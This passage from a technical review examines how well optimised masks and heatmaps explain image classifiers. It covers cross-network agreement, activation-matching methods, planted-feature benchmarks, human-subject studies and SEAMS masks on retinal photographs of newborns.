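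Some correlation is likely in both comparisons because the masks come from the same photographs and the same search. Objects usually sit near the centre of a photograph, and the blurred fill favours edges for any network. The trained and randomised networks also share an architecture. Adebayo and colleagues note that the architecture alone can shape a heatmap, since even an untrained convolutional network produces structured responses to an image.

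The overlap separates the two comparisons better than the correlation does. It is three times as high for the two trained networks as in the other comparison. The measured overlap of 0.127 is also far above chance. On a set of ten images, the average mask values were about 0.017 for ViT-S/16 and 0.012 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, and masks of that size scattered at random would have an overlap of about 0.007. The trained networks therefore agree on more of the pixels that matter most to each mask, although they still disagree on most of them.

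Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the networks using different evidence. Architecture also affects other explanation methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that a ranking on convolutional networks does not reliably hold for transformers. The comparison did not include optimised masks.

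But low agreement between masks can also arise when both networks use the same evidence. In the basket of strawberries, both networks might respond to every berry, while the search happens to keep a different berry for each. A test with exchanged masks gives this explanation mixed support. When ROAD kept 10 percent of the pixels, ViT-S/16 retained 60.3 percent of the class probability with the masks found for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 58.8 percent with its own. The difference is too small to mean much with 100 images, but the transformer's own masks showed no advantage. ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, retained 67.7 percent with its own masks and only 53.6 percent with the transformer's.

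Preservation scores therefore distinguished the two sets of masks on ConvNeXt-Tiny but not on ViT-S/16. ROAD's interpolation may explain some of the similarity on the transformer. Even so, a mask's score is poor evidence that it identifies what a network relied on if a mask made for another network scores equally well.

### What repeat runs prove

Repeat runs on the same network give highly correlated masks, so the disagreement between networks isn't due to the search returning a different mask each time. A network could still have more than one good mask.

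SEAMS runs all start from the same uniform mask but use different random distractors, blurs and crops, so their agreement shows that these have a limited effect. In the four-feature example, a hundred Frank-Wolfe searches from the same start would agree perfectly, although the other pair would do equally well. A better way to look for alternatives would be to start from different masks, or to exclude the pixels from the first result and search again.

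Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, because an edge detector, which ignores the network, is perfectly stable. Masks that vary between runs may accurately reflect a network with several sufficient sets of pixels. Repeat runs overlap by about 0.6 on average, so most of the marked pixels recur, but the exact outline depends partly on chance.

### The same score from different activations

A network can also reach the same score through different internal activations. Suppose the last layer has three units and the class score is their sum. The original photograph produces the activations (3, 1, 0), and the masked one produces (0, 1, 3). Both score 4, so the distortion is 0, even though the first unit, which contributed most to the original score, now contributes nothing.

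Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, argue that insertion and deletion tests can give high scores to explanations of this kind. The paper measures the change in activations in two ways. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences, which gives 6 in the example. Cosine similarity compares the patterns regardless of overall strength, and is 1 for identical patterns but only 0.1 here. If masking doubled every activation, the cosine similarity would still be 1 but the MSE would rise, so the two measures complement each other.

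To test the claim, they built a search that directly optimises the insertion curve. It finds five masks that keep between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, each chosen to maximise the class probability when a single colour replaces the rest. Averaging the five gives a heatmap, much like the multi-rate masks of Macdonald and colleagues.

Zhang and Mcmillan then added a rule to preserve the activations, which they call value matching. As the gradient passes back through the network, the search sets it to zero at any unit where following it would move the activation further from its original value. For example, if a unit's activation was 2 on the original image and is 3 on the masked one, the search zeroes a gradient that would raise it and keeps one that would lower it. A looser version only prevents originally inactive units from switching on.

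These are their results for the network VGG16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the activations measured in the last feature layer. The first three rows are versions of their own method:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | MSE (lower is better) | Cosine (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No activation rule | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.619 | 0.344 |
| Value matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.688 |
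| Inactive units only | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.629 | 0.658 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.583 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.119 | 0.573 | 0.640 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 1.173 | 0.260 |

The search without the activation rule had by far the best insertion score and by far the highest MSE. This is good evidence that an output score can improve while the network's internal activity moves away from the original. But the same search also had the worst deletion score in the table, so a researcher who checked both output scores would already have had a warning.

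The result may also exaggerate the problem for Frank-Wolfe masks. Zhang and Mcmillan's search maximises the class probability, which rewards activations stronger than the original ones. Such activations probably account for much of the MSE of 3.619, since integrated gradients had an even lower cosine similarity but an MSE of only 1.173. Distortion penalises a score that rises above its original value, which should discourage some of this. Zhang and Mcmillan did not include Frank-Wolfe masks, so we can't tell how much it does so without measuring the activations for those masks.

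Their test with completely black images depends less on activation measures. A black image contains no object, so the search should find no evidence of one. Without the activation rule, the search produced a heatmap for 93 to 98 percent of the black images, depending on the network, compared with at most 0.1 percent with value matching.

Another version of the rule only prevented active units from weakening. On VGG16, it produced heatmaps for 95 percent of the black images, although its cosine similarity of 0.628 on photographs was better than that of extremal perturbations. A method can therefore have a fairly high similarity in the last layer and still show evidence that isn't in the image.

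Zhang and Mcmillan also ran a randomisation test on the looser version of their method and published one example, a photograph of a sea lion. As they randomised more layers, the animal gradually disappeared from the heatmap, while edges persisted for longer.

### Whether matching activations solves the problem

Activation measures can detect an omission that distortion misses. Suppose a classifier has one unit for bears and one for snow, both with activation 3, and its "polar bear" score is the larger of the two. A mask that keeps only the bear changes the activations from (3, 3) to (3, 0). The score is still 3, so the distortion is 0, but the MSE between the activations is 4.5. Requiring the search to match activations as well would favour masks that keep some snow.

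But the same measure also penalises masks for leaving out features that don't affect the class score. Suppose the network also has a unit that responds to a tree in the background but has no effect on the "polar bear" score. A correct explanation should omit the tree, but removing it deactivates that unit and raises the MSE, just as removing the snow does.

Weighting each unit by its influence on the score would require finding out which units the classifier relied on, which is the original question applied to units instead of pixels. Zhang and Mcmillan derive their rule from a loss that uses the size of the gradient as such a weight, but the final rule does not depend on that size. They describe the rule as treating all neurons as part of the computation. They also state that preserving activations is only a proxy for preserving the computation itself.

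The choice of layers matters for a similar reason. The first layer still contains most of the detail in the image, so matching it closely would require the mask to keep nearly everything. Matching only the final layer is close to matching the output, which brings back the problem the method was meant to solve. In an experiment on VGG16, value matching gave an MSE of 0.717 when applied only to later layers, 0.559 when applied only to early layers, and 0.545 when applied to all layers. Changes in early layers evidently spread through the network, and value matching in later layers can't undo them.

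In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) include activation preservation in the mask objective. They train a small network to produce the mask for a fixed ResNet-18 classifier, minimising a weighted sum of losses. One penalises differences between the activations for the original and masked images at five layers. Others preserve the class probabilities and the predicted class, including when random content replaces the removed pixels. The rest make the mask small and smooth and push its values towards 0 or 1.

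The published results are example images. The mask for a photograph of a dog keeps about 5 percent of the pixels, and the one for an otter keeps about 2 percent, mostly on its face and fur. When the classifier mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask marked the decorative print on the seat. The print is a plausible cause of the error, but Suhail and colleagues did not test this by removing it from the photograph.

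Suhail and colleagues also report no activation distances and do not compare their masks with one trained without the activation loss, so the examples do not show whether that loss had any effect. A mask that blanks 98 percent of an image must change the early activations almost everywhere. Since they weighted mask size heavily, the activation loss may have remained high. The output was not exactly preserved either, because the dog mask raised the classifier's confidence above its original value.

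Intervening inside the network would test reliance more directly. If a mask keeps the bear and removes the snow, a researcher could switch off the snow unit while the classifier processes the complete photograph. In the two-unit example, the score would stay at 3 and fall only once the bear unit was also off. This would show that either the bear or the snow is enough to produce the score, whichever the mask kept.

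### Networks with planted features

Researchers can also control what the network can learn. If they add a watermark to every photograph of one bird species, a network may learn to recognise the watermark. But it may still recognise the birds, so a heatmap that ignores the watermark isn't necessarily wrong.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) remove this ambiguity in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by changing the labels first. They take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label by a fair coin flip, so the birds contain no information about the labels. They then add a watermark, or another change such as blur or a colour shift, to every photograph with the positive label. A network that ignores this change will be right half the time on average. The chance of reaching 95 percent accuracy on 200 test images by guessing is far below one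 in a billion, so a network with that accuracy must have used the planted change.

A weaker version of the design might keep the original label in, say, 70 percent of cases. A model that relies on the birds alone can then be at most 70 percent accurate, so a model with consistently higher accuracy must be using the planted feature.

The ground truth in earlier benchmarks was less certain. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares explanations between pairs of networks and pairs of images for which the relative importance of features should be known. Zhou and colleagues argue that when both an object and its background match the label, a network can succeed by using the background alone, in which case the object should get no credit even though it is informative. They had found the same weakness in a dataset of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds,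 where a trained network could classify the images accurately from the animals alone or the backgrounds alone.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with randomly assigned labels, and 70 percent of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of a heatmap's weight should fall inside the region that the planted change can affect. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its weight in regions that covered 40 percent of the image. Weight spread at random would have placed 40 percent there.

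They also followed the heatmaps during training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the planted feature, so its share of the heatmap weight should have risen too. This trend was clear only for SHAP with watermarks, and was weak or noisy for the other combinations.

None of the five methods optimises a mask. The closest experiment in the paper uses text models that combine a trained word selector with a classifier that receives only the selected words. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed the articles to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. Almost all the selectors found the articles nearly perfectly.

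The selectors did less well when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were all changed to a randomly chosen article. The models were still more than 97 percent accurate, but the selectors often kept irrelevant articles and missed relevant ones, especially when trained with reinforcement learning. The selected words were enough for a correct prediction, but a reader would have wrongly believed that the irrelevant articles influenced it.

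### How a sufficiency mask would do on planted features

None of the experiments by Adebayo, Trędowicz, Zhang, Suhail, Zhou or Nishankar and their colleagues tested Frank-Wolfe masks. Nishankar and colleagues list FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial images, as covering gradient-based methods, perturbation-based methods, and Grad-CAM and its relatives. Optimised masks could belong to the perturbation group, but the list doesn't name individual methods. Nishankar and colleagues' own 2026 benchmark uses real photographs and checks whether heatmaps fall on the labelled objects, which doesn't show that the classifier used those objects.

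Planted features would be a good test of Frank-Wolfe masks, provided that the scoring penalises low precision but not low recall. Precision is the share of kept pixels that lie in the planted region, and recall is the share of the planted region that the mask keeps. Recall can be low because a sufficient set need not cover the whole region. Suppose a watermark has ten letters and the classifier recognises it from any two of them. A mask that keeps only two letters is a correct sufficient set, with 100 percent precision and about 20 percent recall.

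Photographs without the watermark are harder to score. Zhou and colleagues found that heatmaps often detected a watermark better than its absence. A mask search with a noise fill may return an empty mask for these photographs. If the classifier labels noise as "no watermark", the empty mask already preserves that answer, even though the classifier relied on the region where the watermark would have been.

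The experiment could use photographs with the watermark to test whether better preservation makes an explanation more faithful. Researchers could compute masks of equal size with Frank-Wolfe, projected gradient descent and the heatmap methods, and record the distortion and precision of each. If the masks with lower distortion also had higher precision, across several networks and kinds of planted feature, distortion would be a useful guide to what such networks rely on. If a search lowered the distortion further by adding pixels outside the watermark, the improvement would come from something the network had no reason to learn.

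## Studies with people and clinical images

People may find a faithful explanation useless or an unfaithful one convincing. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by scattered pixels like those Carter and colleagues found. A mask that marks these pixels is faithful, but people who see only meaningless dots still can't predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow around them, a mask that neatly outlines the bear would look right to most people but would be unfaithful.

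An explanation is useful if it helps a person predict, check or correct the model, and plausible if it agrees with what people consider relevant. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a form of confirmation bias in which people mistake plausibility for faithfulness. They see a heatmap on an object, conclude that the network uses the object, and accept the heatmap as correct, although the network may use something else. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) similarly criticises researchers who treat human annotations as the correct explanation for a text classifier.

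### Checking whether a classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Their main study had 320 participants without special training. About half worked with ImageNet photographs and the rest with photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw a photograph, the label chosen by the network ResNet-34 and its confidence, then decided whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw explanations, and each person saw only one kind. Everyone could read a short definition of the label and look at three typical training images of that class.

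One group saw the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues, which are optimised masks. Another saw the output of a salient-object detector, a network that highlights the most eye-catching object and takes no account of the classifier. A third saw the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the photograph. These are the average accuracies in percent:

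| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object map, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On the dogs, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbations or similar images than with no explanation.

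These averages come from a deliberately difficult set of images. The classifier mislabelled two thirds of them, and Nguyen and colleagues had used an adversarial attack to alter half of the mislabelled ones. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, which is more than any group achieved on the dogs. Explanations tended to make participants accept the label, which lowered their accuracy because most labels were wrong.

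For unaltered photographs, Nguyen and colleagues also estimated what the accuracy would be if the classifier made errors as often as it does in practice. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence gave 80.8 percent, people who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 percent, and people shown heatmaps reached up to 88.8 percent. On the dogs, the fixed rule gave 81.1 percent, people shown heatmaps did worse than that, and people shown similar images reached 82.9 percent.

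A faithful mask may not help with this task because it doesn't show whether the label is right. In one example, the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. A mask can correctly mark the bird as the evidence for "lorikeet", but it would probably mark the same bird if the label were correct. Pictures of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the photographed bird lacks, so they give the participant a reason to reject the label.

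The salient-object map contains no information about the classifier, yet on ImageNet it helped people about as much as the two heatmaps that do. Heatmaps may therefore help partly by drawing attention to the object, which a mask can do without being faithful to the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases, including both sets of extremal perturbations. A heatmap that locates the object well is therefore not much more useful than one that doesn't. But these scores do not measure decision preservation, so the study does not show whether masks with lower distortion help people more.

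Extremal perturbations are also only roughly comparable to Frank-Wolfe masks. They maximise the class score instead of preserving it, and each heatmap in the study was the sum of four smooth masks, covering between 2.5 and 20 percent of the image. Nguyen and colleagues dropped simple gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful to people. Frank-Wolfe masks are not required to be smooth, so they might also be too noisy.

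### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly. Their 1,150 online participants studied a classifier's answers on some images and then predicted its answers on new ones. Each participant completed three rounds of five training images and seven test images. They saw explanations only during training, so a heatmap could not reveal the answer during the test, as the masks that encode a class in the position of a pixel could.

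The experiment covered three classifiers. The first was meant to tell huskies from wolves but used the background, the second separated two plant families by their leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each animal classifier had mislabelled half of the images that participants saw, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal.

The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, combined across the three rounds. A score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit. In the first round with huskies and wolves, for example, accuracy was 77.6 percent with Grad-CAM and 55.7 percent without explanations, a ratio of 1.39. The control in the last row is a heatmap that ignores the classifier.

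| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first three methods were significantly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

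Colin and colleagues then checked whether deletion scores predict usefulness. A deletion score measures how far the class score falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. The relation was weak and possibly negative, since some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. This counts against using deletion scores to choose an explanation for people. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself is unimportant, because scattered pixels that merely disrupt the classifier can also produce a good deletion score. The experiment did not test optimised masks or measure preservation.

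Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a classifier uses the ears doesn't help if the two species differ in the shape of their ears. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked across the two classes, using a score that approximates human judgement. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. A mask with lower distortion would have the same problem, because it would still only mark a location.

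### Showing one sufficient set or several

*One Explanation is Not Enough* and *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* are more closely related to sufficiency masks. Participants predicted how a network would respond when part of a photograph was covered. Some saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, some saw a mask from I-GOS, an earlier version of the mask optimiser iGOS++, and others saw a structured attention graph. This graph shows several sufficient sets of image patches and the network's confidence after one or two patches are removed from each. *One Explanation is Not Enough* randomly assigned each participant to one of the three explanation types and asked ten sets of questions.

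According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Grad-CAM and I-GOS both lowered accuracy slightly compared with no explanation, but not significantly. The graphs raised accuracy from an average of 57 percent to 86 percent. The paper suggests that a single heatmap may have led people to overlook the other sufficient sets.

The three strawberries illustrate this mistake. A mask with one berry correctly identifies a sufficient region, but someone who sees it may wrongly predict that covering that berry will change the classifier's answer. The score barely falls while the other two are visible. A better solver wouldn't prevent this mistake, but showing a second mask could. Part of the graphs' advantage must have another cause, however, because they also showed the effect of removing patches, which is close to what participants were asked.

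### Recognition, preference and trust

More recent studies often use easier questions. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, divide an image into shapes such as circles and rectangles and estimate a Shapley value for each. They showed 43 participants masked ImageNet photographs and asked what the object was. Participants named it correctly in 89.7 percent of cases with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 percent with Grad-CAM. When choosing the most interpretable of three heatmaps, participants picked MorphoSHAP 60.1 percent of the time and Grad-CAM 15.2 percent.

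Prabhakaran and colleagues call the first task forward simulation, a term that usually means predicting the model's output. But their participants had to recognise the object, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. A mask that shows only the polar bear would do very well on this test, even for the classifier that relies on snow. The preference test has the same weakness, and the two tests gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM.

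*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient heatmaps. The statements they rated from 1 to 5 included that the explanation "provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and that they trusted the classification. Sufficiency here is a reader's impression, whereas the sufficiency of a set of pixels depends on what the classifier does. A persuasive but false heatmap could get high ratings on both statements.

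*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires. It describes a study with animal photographs in which researchers first asked people which features of an animal they expected to matter, then compared their answers with the explanations they preferred. This comparison can show whether people simply choose the heatmap that confirms their expectations.

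None of these three 2026 studies tested optimised sparse masks. A useful experiment would show one group Frank-Wolfe masks, another SEAMS masks and a third heatmaps, all for the same classifier, then ask everyone to predict the classifier's answers on new images shown without explanations. Planting a feature would also let researchers measure faithfulness and usefulness separately.

### SEAMS on retinal photographs

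Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on a private collection of 18,690 retinal images of 243 newborns from the University Children's Hospital in Kraków, taken between 2013 and 2023. Doctors use such images to look for retinopathy of prematurity, in which blood vessels grow abnormally and can eventually detach the retina. The classifier was a ConvNeXt-Small network, and the search used the same settings as for ImageNet.

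Trędowicz and colleagues report that the masks emphasised the course, winding and width of the blood vessels. The masks also marked plume-like structures at the border between the parts of the retina with and without vessels, where a ridge can form as the disease progresses. Doctors examine all of these features when they judge the severity of the disease.

On the same kind of deletion test as for ImageNet, SEAMS scored 65.89 and SmoothGrad 62.79 (higher is better), but the difference was not statistically significant. SEAMS scored significantly higher than the other four methods, which ranged from 58.58 to 62.20. The comparison included no other optimised masks. Such rankings also depend heavily on the images and the network. SmoothGrad came second here but last on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, where it scored 40.2 and SEAMS scored 68.1.

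According to Trędowicz and colleagues, this score measures whether the mask captures information that matters to the classifier's prediction, while an expert judges whether that information makes clinical sense. They consider expert assessment particularly important for medical images but do not want it to replace the score.

However, their account of the retinal test describes no blinded ratings by clinicians and gives no number of raters, rating scale or measure of agreement between raters. Three of the authors are affiliated with a medical college, so the descriptions may draw on medical knowledge, but people who know which method produced a mask can easily see what they hope to see. In a blinded test, clinicians could first mark the relevant structures on the original photographs, then rate masks from several methods in random order without knowing their source. Some masks should come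 from a randomised network, to show how often a meaningless mask looks convincing.

### What agreement with an expert can show

If an expert approves of a mask, the marked region is medically sensible, but the classifier may not have used it the way the expert would. A doctor and a network may both pick out the same pixels of a vessel, the doctor because the vessel winds and the network because of its brightness or its contrast with the surrounding tissue.

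The vessels could also stand out because a search with a blurred fill tends to favour edges, and many of the sharpest lines in a retinal photograph are blood vessels. Trędowicz and colleagues ran their randomisation test on ImageNet photographs. Repeating it on the retinal images would show how strongly a network that has learned nothing about the disease also favours the vessels. Numerical measures based on domain knowledge have similar limits. *SSplain* reports that its masks selected wider and more winding vessels than those of competing methods, which makes its masks more plausible but does not show that the classifier measured width or winding.

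Other work on sufficient pixels also often uses agreement with people as a test. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) considers its minimal sets reasonably placed because they almost always lie within or overlap the region that people outlined as the object. This is a sensible check for obvious failures, but it would count against a correct mask if the classifier relied on the background.

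*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) compares how closely masks match the regions people marked with how much the masks affect a model. Deleting the marked regions affected the model much more than deleting random regions of the same size, so human judgement was informative about what mattered to the model. However, some masks that matched the human ones less closely had larger effects than masks that matched them better.

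Editing the photographs would test the retinal classifier more directly. Researchers could straighten a winding vessel while keeping its width, brightness and position as similar as possible, and check whether the score for severe disease falls. They could then restore the winding and change only the brightness. If only the straightening changed the score, the classifier would be using the vessel much as a doctor does.
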